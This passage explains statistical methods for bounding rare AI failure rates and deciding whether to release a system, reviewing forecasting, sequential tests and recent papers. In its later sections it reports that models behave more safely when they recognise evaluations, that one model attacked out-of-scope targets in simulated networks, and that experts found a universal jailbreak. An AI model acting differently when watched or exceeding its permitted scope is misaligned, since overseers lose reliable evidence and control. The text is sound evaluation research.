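Testers also use extreme value methods to predict how bad the worst case will be among far more inputs than they can test. If the test and deployment inputs come independently from the same distribution, and no two have equal risk, every input is equally likely to be the riskiest. After a test of 1,000 inputs, the riskiest of the next 90,000 therefore has a 98.9% chance of being riskier than every tested input. Testers can also apply the exact limit for a test with no failures to conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of inputs are riskier than the worst one tested. This does not limit how much riskier those inputs are, so any forecast of the worst case needs an assumption about the tail.

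In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assume that the tail follows a simple curve. For each query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which gives information about risk even if no answer in the test is harmful. They convert each probability $p$ to the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$ and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. On this line, $-\ln p$ for the riskiest of $n$ queries shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

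For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries asked four models for information about 19 dangerous substances. Most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes much more computation. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures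 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so if a tester used them as upper limits, they would cover the true value only about 66% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the transformed scores, was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a useful harmful answer by repeated sampling, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They leave uncertainty estimates to future work, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests.

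Angell and colleagues propose using importance sampling to improve the estimates for each query that these forecasts use. They predicted the highest risk among unseen queries well, but they had split their 7,725 rewordings at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. Each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request appeared in both groups. The result therefore provides little evidence about new kinds of requests.

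In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain why new kinds of input can make the forecast wrong. Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to a kind that makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of one million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. The fitted line describes only the common prompts, so the forecast can be far too low.

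They tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Their analysis also helps explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more often too high. When the tail is straight, the usual way of placing the highest scores on the graph makes the forecast too high on average. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low, and a missing kind of input makes it too low.

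Schwarzer and Niekum address the problem by changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small group and a large one, use the small group to forecast the highest risks in the large one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. They allow a risk score to influence training only when this would lower the score, which discourages the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

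In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, training reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60, while training the model directly to reduce risk lowered that error by a factor of less than six. In a grid world with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as from training the agent to perform better. The improvement was smaller on real toxic prompts. There, a variant designed to change the model as little as possible reduced one small model's squared error by a median factor of 3.3, which means the error itself fell by a little less than half.

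Training can straighten the tail only for the kinds of input in the training set. Even if the tail were perfectly straight, random variation in the highest test scores would still cause forecast error, so a tester would need an interval around the forecast. The interval's coverage would depend on whether deployment contains kinds of input absent from both training and testing.

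## Turning an upper limit into a release rule

A developer who has a valid upper limit on a system's risk still has to decide whether to release the system. The simplest *release rule* is to release it only if the upper limit is below a tolerance fixed in advance. Let $\theta$ be the true risk, which may be a failure rate or an expected shortfall, $\theta_0$ the tolerance and $U$ the upper limit. If $\theta$ is at or above $\theta_0$, a limit below the tolerance is also below the true risk, so

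$$P(\text{release})=P(U<\theta_0)\ \le\ P(U<\theta)\ \le\ \delta.$$

The last step, the finite-sample guarantee, keeps the probability of a *false release* (releasing a system whose risk exceeds the tolerance) at or below $\delta$ at every sample size.

An asymptotic limit gives no such protection. With 300 runs and a tolerance of 1%, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes under the Wald limit 19.8% of the time instead of 5%. Smaller tests can be far worse, because the Wald limit is zero after any test without a failure. Ten runs without a failure would be enough for release, and an agent that fails in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of passing that test.

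### What to fix before the test

The proof holds only if the tolerance and the definition of a failure are fixed before the tester sees the results. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs with no failures allowed, sees one failure and decides that it was not severe enough to count. If the tester would always excuse a single failure, the chance of passing an agent that fails 1% of the time rises from 5% to 20%.

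*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for approving AI agents for business use. For tail risks, the procedure requires the tester to specify the loss, tail fraction, tolerance and confidence level before seeing the test results. A complete plan also covers the other choices in this table.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | A score from 0 to 1, from a named judge and written instructions |
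| Severity that counts as a failure | A loss of 1 |
| Tail fraction, for expected shortfall | The worst 5% |
| Tolerance | A failure rate of 1% |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Independent unit | The scenario |
| Result that means "test further" | Exactly one failure in the first 368 runs |

The system must also stay the same. In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) freeze the model together with its prompts, tools, guardrails and human checks, and treat any change as a reason to evaluate again. Writing thresholds down can also expose mistakes. In their pilot at a bank, the supposedly stricter of two thresholds for irrelevant content was actually looser.

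Each extra chance to pass adds to the false-release probability, so the error calculation must include any further testing. Extending a 299-run test to 473 runs after one failure raises that probability to 7.6%. The plan in the table avoids this by starting with 368 independent runs. The developer releases the agent if there are no failures and refuses it if there are two or more. After exactly one failure, the developer makes 129 more runs and releases the agent only if none of them fails. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 2.5% chance of passing at each stage, for a total just under 5%.

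An agent with a 0.1% failure rate passes this two-stage test about 92% of the time and needs about 400 runs on average. It passes a single test with one failure allowed equally often, but that test always takes 473 runs.

### The chance of refusing a safe system

A release rule can achieve a low false-release probability by rejecting almost every agent. If the rule requires 299 runs with no failures, an agent with a 1% failure rate passes 5% of the time, but an agent with a 0.1% failure rate, a tenth of the allowed rate, passes only 74% of the time. Longer tests that allow a few failures distinguish the two agents better.

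| Failures allowed | Runs | Passes at 1% | Passes at 0.5% | Passes at 0.2% | Passes at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 5% | 57% | 98% | 99.9% |

To have a 90% chance of passing the 299-run test, an agent needs a failure rate of about 0.035%, or 1/28 of the tolerance. With 1,049 runs and five failures allowed, a rate of 0.30% is enough for the same chance. A developer who expects an agent's failure rate to be only slightly below the tolerance therefore needs many more runs than the minimum of 299.

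The same problem arises with expected shortfall, whose true value is 0.232 for the agent in the running example. If the tolerance is 0.25, the fixed-threshold limit from 1,000 runs falls below it only when no run has a severe failure, so this acceptable agent passes 13.5% of the time. Because its true value is close to the tolerance, a 90% chance of release would take roughly 18,000 runs.

Both error rates affect the share of released systems that are unsafe. Suppose 90% of the agents that a laboratory tests fail in 1% of runs and the rest fail in 0.1%. With the 299-run test, about 38% of the released agents would be ones that fail in 1% of runs. If the test always passed the safer agents, this share would only fall to 31%. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) derive a bound with the same structure for workflows that decide whether to release individual answers.

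### Several candidates and repeated attempts

A 5% false-release probability applies to one test of one system. If a developer tests five candidates that all fail in 1% of runs, each on 299 fresh runs, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.0495)^5\approx 22\%.$$

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. With five candidates, each test must have an error probability of at most 1%, which requires 459 runs without a failure instead of 299. The chance of any false release is then at most 5%, even if the candidates' results depend on one another because they share scenarios. But a candidate with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes 63% of the time instead of 74%.

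Retesting one unchanged system creates the same problem. An agent with a 1% failure rate that takes a fresh 299-run test every week has a 93% chance of passing at least once in a year. Cho and Sun prove more generally that a developer who keeps checking will eventually get a misleadingly good result if the chance of one never drops below some positive level.

Developers more often retest after a fix. The repaired agent is a new system, so earlier clean runs don't count towards its test. The scenarios should also be new, because the developer may have fixed only the failures that the old scenarios revealed. Chatrath and colleagues require fresh test cases after any change made in response to the results.

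Fresh cases make each test valid on its own, but the chance that some unsafe version passes still grows with the number of attempts. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can give attempt $j$ an error probability of $0.05/(j(j+1))$. These probabilities add up to at most 5% however many attempts there are. With no failures allowed, the first attempt needs 368 runs, the second 477, the third 546 and the tenth 766.

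A developer who keeps modifying an agent until a version passes is making one release decision with many chances to get it wrong, so the correction should cover the whole series of versions. The alternative is to treat each version as a separate system with its own 5% error allowance. Chatrath and colleagues do this by default, with each claim covering one target and one frozen configuration, but they call for a joint procedure when a claim covers several.

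### Many kinds of harm

If a developer releases an agent only when it passes separate tests for data loss, password leaks, fraud and other harms, the false-release probability needs no correction for the number of tests. This is because an agent that is unsafe in any category has to pass the test for that category, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Requiring a system to pass every category's test can block safe systems. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% in each of ten categories passes ten independent 299-run tests that allow no failures only about 5% of the time. With 628 runs and two failures allowed per category, it passes all ten 77% of the time. Ali and colleagues note that their all-or-nothing rule rejects more systems as the number of measures grows, and they recommend including only measures tied to a material harm.

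A developer needs a correction when it makes a separate claim about each category and wants all the published claims to be true together. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several dangerous capabilities at once. Both start from a *p-value* for each capability, which here is the probability of seeing so few successes if the true success rate equaled the safety threshold.

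Bonferroni compares every p-value with $\delta/m$, where $m$ is the number of capabilities. Simes's method compares the $j$-th smallest with $j\delta/m$, which is easier to meet. But in its basic form, it shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold, not which one. It also requires the results to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways, whereas Bonferroni allows any dependence.

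### Choosing the best of several models

Picking the model with the best result is another form of repeated testing, because the winner is often partly lucky. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) compared 24 language model configurations on 11 benchmarks, using every combination of six models, two system prompts and two sampling settings. A jury of three models scored each answer from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). It aimed to find a configuration with a high *floor*, a score that at least 90% of its answers reach. In terms of loss, the floor is an upper limit on the tail threshold for the worst 10%.

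The method has three steps:

1. On 4,000 prompts, take the score at each configuration's lowest 7.5% as its proposed floor.
2. On 2,500 fresh prompts, count the answers below that floor. If the floor is too high, each answer has at least a 10% chance of falling below it, so an exact binomial test can rule this out when the count is low enough.
3. Correct for the 24 tests with *Holm's method*, then choose the configuration with the highest certified floor.

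Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/24$, the next with $0.05/23$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose $m$ of the proposed floors are too high. When the method first reaches one of them, at least $m$ floors remain uncertified, so the threshold is at most $0.05/m$ and the chance of certifying any of the $m$ is at most 5%. Holm's thresholds are never lower than Bonferroni's, so the method certifies everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. In an example from Shihab and colleagues, the configuration with the highest floor has the tenth-smallest p-value, 0.002885, which is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.002083 but below Holm's threshold of 0.003333.

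Over 500 repetitions, the floor of the chosen configuration was valid 96.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% for a nominal 95% bootstrap limit. Average scores would have suggested a different choice, since the configuration with the best average ranked 18th by the lowest 10% of its scores.

Certification requires a large sample. The method chose no configuration in 18.4% of repetitions with 500 fresh prompts, compared with 2.4% with 2,500. Shihab and colleagues also give sample sizes for an older version of the method, which computes a limit for every candidate from a single set of scores. For 20 candidates in simulated control tasks, they list which of the sorted scores is a valid lower limit on the 10% quantile.

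| Independent trajectories | Score that serves as the limit |
|---|---|
| 50 | None |
| 100 | 3rd lowest |
| 200 | 9th lowest |
| 500 | 32nd lowest |
| 1,000 | 74th lowest |

With 50 trajectories, even the lowest score is not a valid limit. The probability that all 50 scores lie above the true quantile is $0.9^{50}\approx0.5\%$, twice the 0.25% allowed for each of the 20 candidates. A valid limit requires at least 57 trajectories, compared with 29 if there were only one candidate. When Shihab and colleagues treated consecutive pieces of trajectories as independent, coverage fell from 95.7% to 91.8%, and to 83.9% with stronger dependence.

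Shihab and colleagues stress that the certificate applies to the jury's scores, not to harm itself. Because it concerns a quantile, it also doesn't limit how bad the lowest 10% of answers can be.

### Watching results as they arrive

Testers often want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945, allows this by comparing two possible failure rates after every run. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 1% and the developer hopes that the true rate is 0.1%. The tester starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it as follows:

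$$\text{no failure: multiply by }\frac{0.999}{0.99}\approx1.0091,\qquad \text{failure: multiply by }\frac{0.001}{0.01}=0.1.$$

The tester releases the agent when the ratio reaches 20 and refuses it when the ratio falls to 1/20. If the agent never fails, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 runs. One failure delays release to run 587 and two delay it to run 842, unless the failures come early enough to cause a refusal.

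An agent with a 0.1% failure rate passes this sequential test about 98% of the time and needs about 420 runs on average. The same agent passes the fixed test with two failures allowed 97% of the time, but that test takes 628 runs, so the sequential test needs about a third fewer. The sequential test also rejects most agents with a 1% failure rate, and it averages about 250 runs for them.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that a sequential test can cut the average number of trials by up to 40%, with no weaker guarantees, if the capability is absent, meaning that its success rate is below a stated threshold but not necessarily zero. Because the saving is an average, a single sequential test can take longer than the fixed-length one. The saving also depends on which fixed-length test is used for comparison. A 299-run test that allows no failures is shorter than the shortest sequential test that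 can end in release, but an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail it 26% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities used too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For illustration, if a model never succeeds in 50 trials, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 5.8%, so a test of that size can't show that the rate is below 1%.

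### Why continuous checking is safe

The ratio in the sequential test is an example of an *e-process*. This is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the system is unsafe, has an expected next value no higher than its current value. *Ville's inequality* states that the probability of such a process ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$:

$$P\left(\sup_{n\ge1}E_n\ge\frac1\delta\right)\le\delta.$$

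$E_n$ is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the next run will not fail. If the agent fails in at least 1% of runs, bets at suitable odds don't make money on average, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. This 5% bound covers the whole test, however long it runs, so the tester can check the results after every run and stop or extend the test at any time.

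*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses bets that multiply the gambler's money by $1+\lambda p_0$ after a clean run and by $1-\lambda(1-p_0)$ after a failure, where $p_0$ is the tolerance and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. At a tolerance of 1%, the largest possible bet reproduces the familiar test that allows no failures. The bet in the previous example is slightly smaller.

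| Share of money lost after a failure | Runs to release with no failures | Extra runs after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | Release is no longer possible |
| 90% (the SPRT above) | 332 | 255 |
| 50% | 595 | 139 |

Larger bets work better for an agent that almost never fails than for one that may fail occasionally. The tester can change the bet size during the test, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

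Khosravi and Huo apply the method to a released model that an organisation keeps updating. Their example is a hospital assistant for which an automatic check may flag at most 5% of released answers. The method keeps a separate e-process for each of 15 possible confidence thresholds, divides the permitted error among them and uses the most permissive threshold with enough evidence. If none qualifies, it withholds answers.

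The guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, but it allows the share of flagged answers to exceed 5% by a margin that shrinks as the number of released answers grows. The theorem doesn't give the constants in this margin, but if the constant in its main term were 1, the margin after 1,000 answers would be about seven percentage points, which is more than the 5% limit itself. The theorem also assumes that the model's risk stays sufficiently stable between restarts of the e-processes. A developer who needs a firm limit before release is better off testing a frozen system.

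An e-process also needs valid evidence at every step. Cho and Sun study workflows that generate an answer, score it and revise it until the score seems good enough. They compare each score with those of a reference pool of wrong answers that scored unusually well, convert the comparison into a p-value and feed it into an e-process. The false-release guarantee covers tasks that the workflow can't reliably solve, but only if the pool's scores are at least as hard to beat as those that arise on such tasks.

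### READY and EnterpriseVal

READY, the procedure by Chatrath and colleagues, evaluates an agent together with its human reviewers. In a clinical case study, each of 16 agents answered questions about patient records and stated its confidence. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and human reviewers would handle the rest. Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases, kept it fixed and tested the result on another 375. An agent qualified if the 95% lower limit on the share of correct outcomes was at least 76%.

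Fifteen of the 16 agents qualified, one of them only by sending every case to a reviewer. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% but did not qualify because its lower limit was 72.5%. To allow for luck in choosing the threshold, Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above the target during development. With this margin, 95% of the agents' configurations qualified across a range of targets, compared with 46% without it.

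The interval combines an exact Clopper–Pearson limit for the automatically accepted answers with an assumed 90% success rate for human review. It treats the observed share of accepted answers as fixed, although that share would vary in a new sample. The method's general description includes this variation in the limit, but the case study's calculation omits it. The effect is small here, since including the variation would lower the 76.4% limit for GPT-5.6-Luna, which qualified by the narrowest margin, by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Strictly, the omission still removes the 95% guarantee for the combined system, but the assumed success rate for human review matters more.

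For severe harms, READY includes an optional test that requires an upper limit on expected shortfall to be below a tolerance. The standard method computes this limit with the percentile bootstrap, which is only asymptotically valid. The tester must report the effective number of tail observations and, if the limit is too imprecise, declare the evidence insufficient rather than relax the tolerance.

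That safeguard can miss the most dangerous case. In the running example, the tester would report 50 tail observations, which looks adequate. The agent should fail at a tolerance of 0.22, but it would pass in the 13.5% of tests that contain no severe failure, because the bootstrap limit in those tests is exactly 0.2.

EnterpriseVal uses two thresholds for each measure, a looser *outer* one and a stricter *inner* one. A system that fails any outer threshold is rejected, and one that passes every inner threshold can be used widely. A system in between can be used only with extra review or a narrower scope. For unsupported statements in credit reports, the outer threshold was 10% and the inner one 5%. If the tester compares the same valid upper limit with both thresholds, the second one doesn't increase the chance of treating a system too leniently, because that error can happen at either threshold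 only if the limit is below the true rate.

Ali and colleagues recommend Wilson or Agresti–Coull intervals for proportions near 0 or 1 and a clustered bootstrap for related items. All three methods are approximate. In the bank pilot, they compared point estimates with the thresholds because the pilot hadn't recorded sample sizes or intervals. Llama 4 had 3.2% unsupported statements, which passed the inner threshold. If this meant that eight of 250 independent statements were unsupported, the exact upper limit would be 5.7%, and the model would qualify only for restricted use. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot illustrates the rule but doesn't establish that the systems pass it.

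EnterpriseVal's sample-size formula also gives too small a sample when errors are rare. For an error rate near 1.6% and a gap of five percentage points between the thresholds, it gives about 25 statements. Even if none of the 25 were unsupported, the exact upper limit would be 11.3%, above both thresholds. When an interval spans both thresholds, EnterpriseVal calls for more samples, but its algorithm doesn't correct for the additional chance to pass.

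| Procedure | What it limits | Interval | Guaranteed at the actual sample size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| READY, clinical study | Share of correct outcomes | Exact for accepted answers, with their share treated as fixed | No, but the error is small here |
| READY, optional tail test | Expected shortfall | Percentile bootstrap | No |
| EnterpriseVal | Error rates and other measures | Wilson, Agresti–Coull or clustered bootstrap | No |
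| StepCOPS | Tail threshold of judge scores | Exact binomial test with Holm's correction | Yes, for independent prompts |

Developers could use exact limits in READY and EnterpriseVal without changing the rest of either procedure. The change would matter most for READY's tail test. On the running example's severity scale, 375 independent cases without a severe failure give a fixed-threshold limit of 0.327, while the bootstrap limit stays at 0.2.

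## Whether a binding release decision can rest on these limits

A limit that is valid at every sample size protects a developer against lucky test results, but only for runs like those in the test. A release decision concerns later runs, in which other people choose the inputs and the system may behave differently. Before treating the limit as binding, a developer needs a separate argument that links the test to deployment, and more runs of the same test can't provide one.

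### Inputs that differ from deployment

Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the system fails on input $x$. A test that draws its inputs from a distribution $Q$ puts an upper limit on the average $E_Q[h(x)]$. The developer wants to know $E_P[h(x)]$, the average over deployment inputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that the first average places no limit on the second without a further assumption, since all the failures may come from a type of request that the test almost never includes but users send constantly.

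One way to extend the test's upper limit on the failure rate to deployment is to assume that no input is more than $R$ times as common in deployment as in the test, and multiply the limit by $R$. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a limit of 0.30% becomes 6% if $R=20$. As with importance sampling, the assumption has to hold even for inputs that the test never drew.

The gap between tests and ordinary use can be large. The same paper compared the prompts in two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a word-based measure that gives identical prompts a score of 1, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 when compared with one another but only 0.057 when compared with the real queries. A second measure, based on a neural network, gave almost the same figures. The low similarity to real queries is unsurprising, since few ordinary users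 ask for malware. The benchmarks may be much closer to the requests of real attackers, but according to the paper, no large public collection of such requests is known.

If the difference lies only in how common each type of request is, a developer can correct for it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries of that type. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku. It refused 97.8% of the test prompts about self-harm, which make up 0.05% of real queries, so about one real query in 90,000 would be a self-harm request that the model answers. For sexual content, the refusal rate was 84.8% and the share of queries 5.93%, which gives about one in 110. (Their table prints 0.12% for sexual content and 1.15% for violence and extremism. The refusal rates and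 query shares in the same table give 0.90% and 0.15%, so the two results seem to have changed places.)

A tester can do the same calculation with an upper limit. If a type of request makes up at most 1% of traffic, and 520 prompts of that type produce no harmful answer, the 95% upper limit of 0.57% for that type corresponds to 0.0057% of all uses, or about one in 17,500. The calculation requires the 520 prompts to be a random sample of the requests of that type that users would write.

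The best source of test inputs is therefore a random sample of real traffic. A new system has no traffic yet, and its predecessor's traffic is an imperfect substitute because users may give a more capable agent harder tasks. Some conditions are also too dangerous or too secret to recreate. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* gives classified networks, advanced laboratories and real crises as examples.

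### Users who search for failures

A failure rate per prompt describes users who aren't trying to cause failures, but attackers choose their prompts for that purpose. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.001, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better because they learn from failed attempts and share the methods that work.

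Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes such a search. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a *universal jailbreak* for GPT-5.5, a method that bypasses the safeguards across requests in general. Once such a method circulates, the failure rate on ordinary prompts no longer describes the risk from people who use it. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

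Testers can allow for attackers by treating each *campaign*, rather than each prompt, as an independent trial. A campaign is one complete attempt by an attacker to break the system. An expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last answer has run one trial, not 100. If 20 independent campaigns all fail, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% upper limit on the success rate of a campaign is 13.9%. That limit applies to attackers with the same skill, time and tools as the testers.

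Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They show how much tools can matter with a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With better *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, it exploited 71% in a single attempt. An interval around the first figure would not have helped predict the second, however many runs it used, because the model with its new tools was a different system.

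A failed campaign is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models. Its failure lowers the odds that the tested model is unsafe by a factor of nine if it breaks 10% of acceptable models, but by a factor of only 1.5 if it breaks 85% of them. A laboratory can measure how often a campaign breaks unsafe models by testing it on a reference model known to be unsafe, but the paper reports that laboratories almost never publish this rate.

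### Models that recognise a test

A third difference arises if the system can tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

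A model's recognition that it is being evaluated matters for a limit only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found experimental evidence that it does, with models taking fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being evaluated. The problem persists in newer models. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is remarkably aware of evaluations. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

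A system that recognises tests can affect an upper limit in the same way as a judge that misses failures. Suppose the system recognises a share $a$ of test runs and never fails in them, but fails at its deployment rate in the rest. The tester then has to divide the upper limit by $1-a$. With 1,000 clean runs and $a=0.8$, the limit rises from 0.30% to 1.5%. If the system recognises every run, the test gives no upper limit.

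The tester needs an upper limit on $a$, which is hard to get. Counting the runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test gives only a rough lower limit, because the model may recognise other tests without writing so. Recognition may also make a system look less safe, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks that it would avoid in deployment. AISI ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks, where it sometimes attacked targets that it had recognised as out of scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that the action was harmless, and that AISI said awareness of the simulation could have affected the model's behaviour.

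### The number of uses

Even if the test matches deployment exactly, a low failure rate can produce many failures over many uses. A system whose failure rate equals a limit of $10^{-4}$ would fail about 100 times in a million uses. To show with 95% confidence that $N$ uses will produce less than one failure on average, a tester needs about $3N$ runs without a failure.

For some harms, even one failure is unacceptable. To show that the chance of any failure in $N$ uses is at most 5%, the tester must show that the failure rate is below about $0.051/N$, which takes about $58N$ runs without a failure. If the release decision rests on testing alone, a deployment of one million uses would require about 58 million test runs.

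*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates where clean tests stop being useful. It compares two hypotheses: that the failure rate is $p$, and that it is a lower rate $rp$. After $n$ clean runs, the odds of the higher rate against the lower one change by the factor

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

A value near 1 means that the test has provided almost no evidence. The paper takes $r=0.5$, assumes that nobody can afford more than 100,000 independent trials, and asks that a clean test at least halve the odds. Solving for $p$ gives a boundary of

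$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{\ln 2}{100{,}000\times0.5}\approx1.4\times10^{-5}.$$

Below this rate, no affordable clean test can halve the odds that the system fails at rate $p$ rather than $p/2$. If the odds must fall tenfold, the boundary rises to $4.6\times10^{-5}$. If the alternative is a system that never fails ($r=0$), the boundary for halving the odds drops to $0.7\times10^{-5}$. An exact confidence limit requires none of these choices and is about $3\times10^{-5}$ after 100,000 clean runs. The paper's formula is therefore most useful in planning, when a developer must decide whether a test could produce useful evidence.

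The paper also bases the required change in the odds on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses are equally plausible before the test. The odds must then fall by a factor of 100. This requires 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

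The paper audits eight evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to show a failure rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to show one below 0.1%. Comparing two models is harder. If one model has a failure rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the largest suite has a 59% chance of detecting the difference, and AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a 23% chance. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

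These results depend only on the number of prompts in each suite, and the audit assumes that the prompts are independent. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, for example, includes 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too much. The audit shows that the suites are too small to support claims about rare harms, but it doesn't show that the larger suites would support such claims if their prompts were clustered.

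According to the paper, at a failure rate of 1% and with 520 prompts, a clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one failure. Both results are reassuring, because a system that fails in 1% of runs would fail about five times in such a test, so even a single failure favours the lower rate. The finding therefore does not mean that a clean test outweighs evidence of danger.

### When a finite test can cover other conditions

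*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies the general link between tests and untested conditions. It separates claims about averages from claims that a rule always holds.

For averages, they consider several environments, each with its own distribution of tasks, and ask when one test can certify performance in all of them. The number of observations needed depends on the *$\chi^2$-radius* of the environments. The $\chi^2$-divergence of an environment $P$ from a test distribution $Q$ is

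$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=E_Q\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^2\right]-1,$$

which is the variance of the importance-sampling weights. The radius is usually defined as the largest divergence from any environment to the best single test distribution. A small radius means that one well-chosen test can serve all the environments. If users bring a kind of task that no test distribution covers, the divergence is infinite.

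Tests of a system's inputs and outputs provably can't, in general, certify that a rule always holds, such as "this agent never deletes backups". This is true even when the tester knows that the system belongs to a restricted class, such as logical circuits of bounded size. For example, if a program misbehaves only after one particular 64-bit input, a million random tests have about a one in 18 trillion chance of finding that input. A developer who needs a rule without exceptions has to inspect how the system is built or enforce the rule from outside, for instance by denying the agent permission to delete backups.

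### What laws, companies and benchmarks require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to a binding release rule. Companies that sign it agree not to continue developing, selling or using a model unless they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers, justify them and add a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the possibility that tests did not bring out the model's full abilities.

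The code's measures on estimating and accepting risk do not set a maximum failure rate or a confidence level. Companies must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates, which can be purely qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical". Like the code, an example framework by the evaluation organisation METR (2025) calls for appropriate safety margins and for evaluations with internal and external validity.

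The code calls for a detailed justification of each decision to proceed, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer could still state a finite-sample limit in the justification and list failures of its assumptions about inputs, attackers and test recognition among those conditions. But a developer could also satisfy the code's wording with a risk score and no interval.

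In the United States, California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also leaves developers to set their own risk thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use, but the act doesn't specify how improbable such a harm must be or how confident the developer must be.

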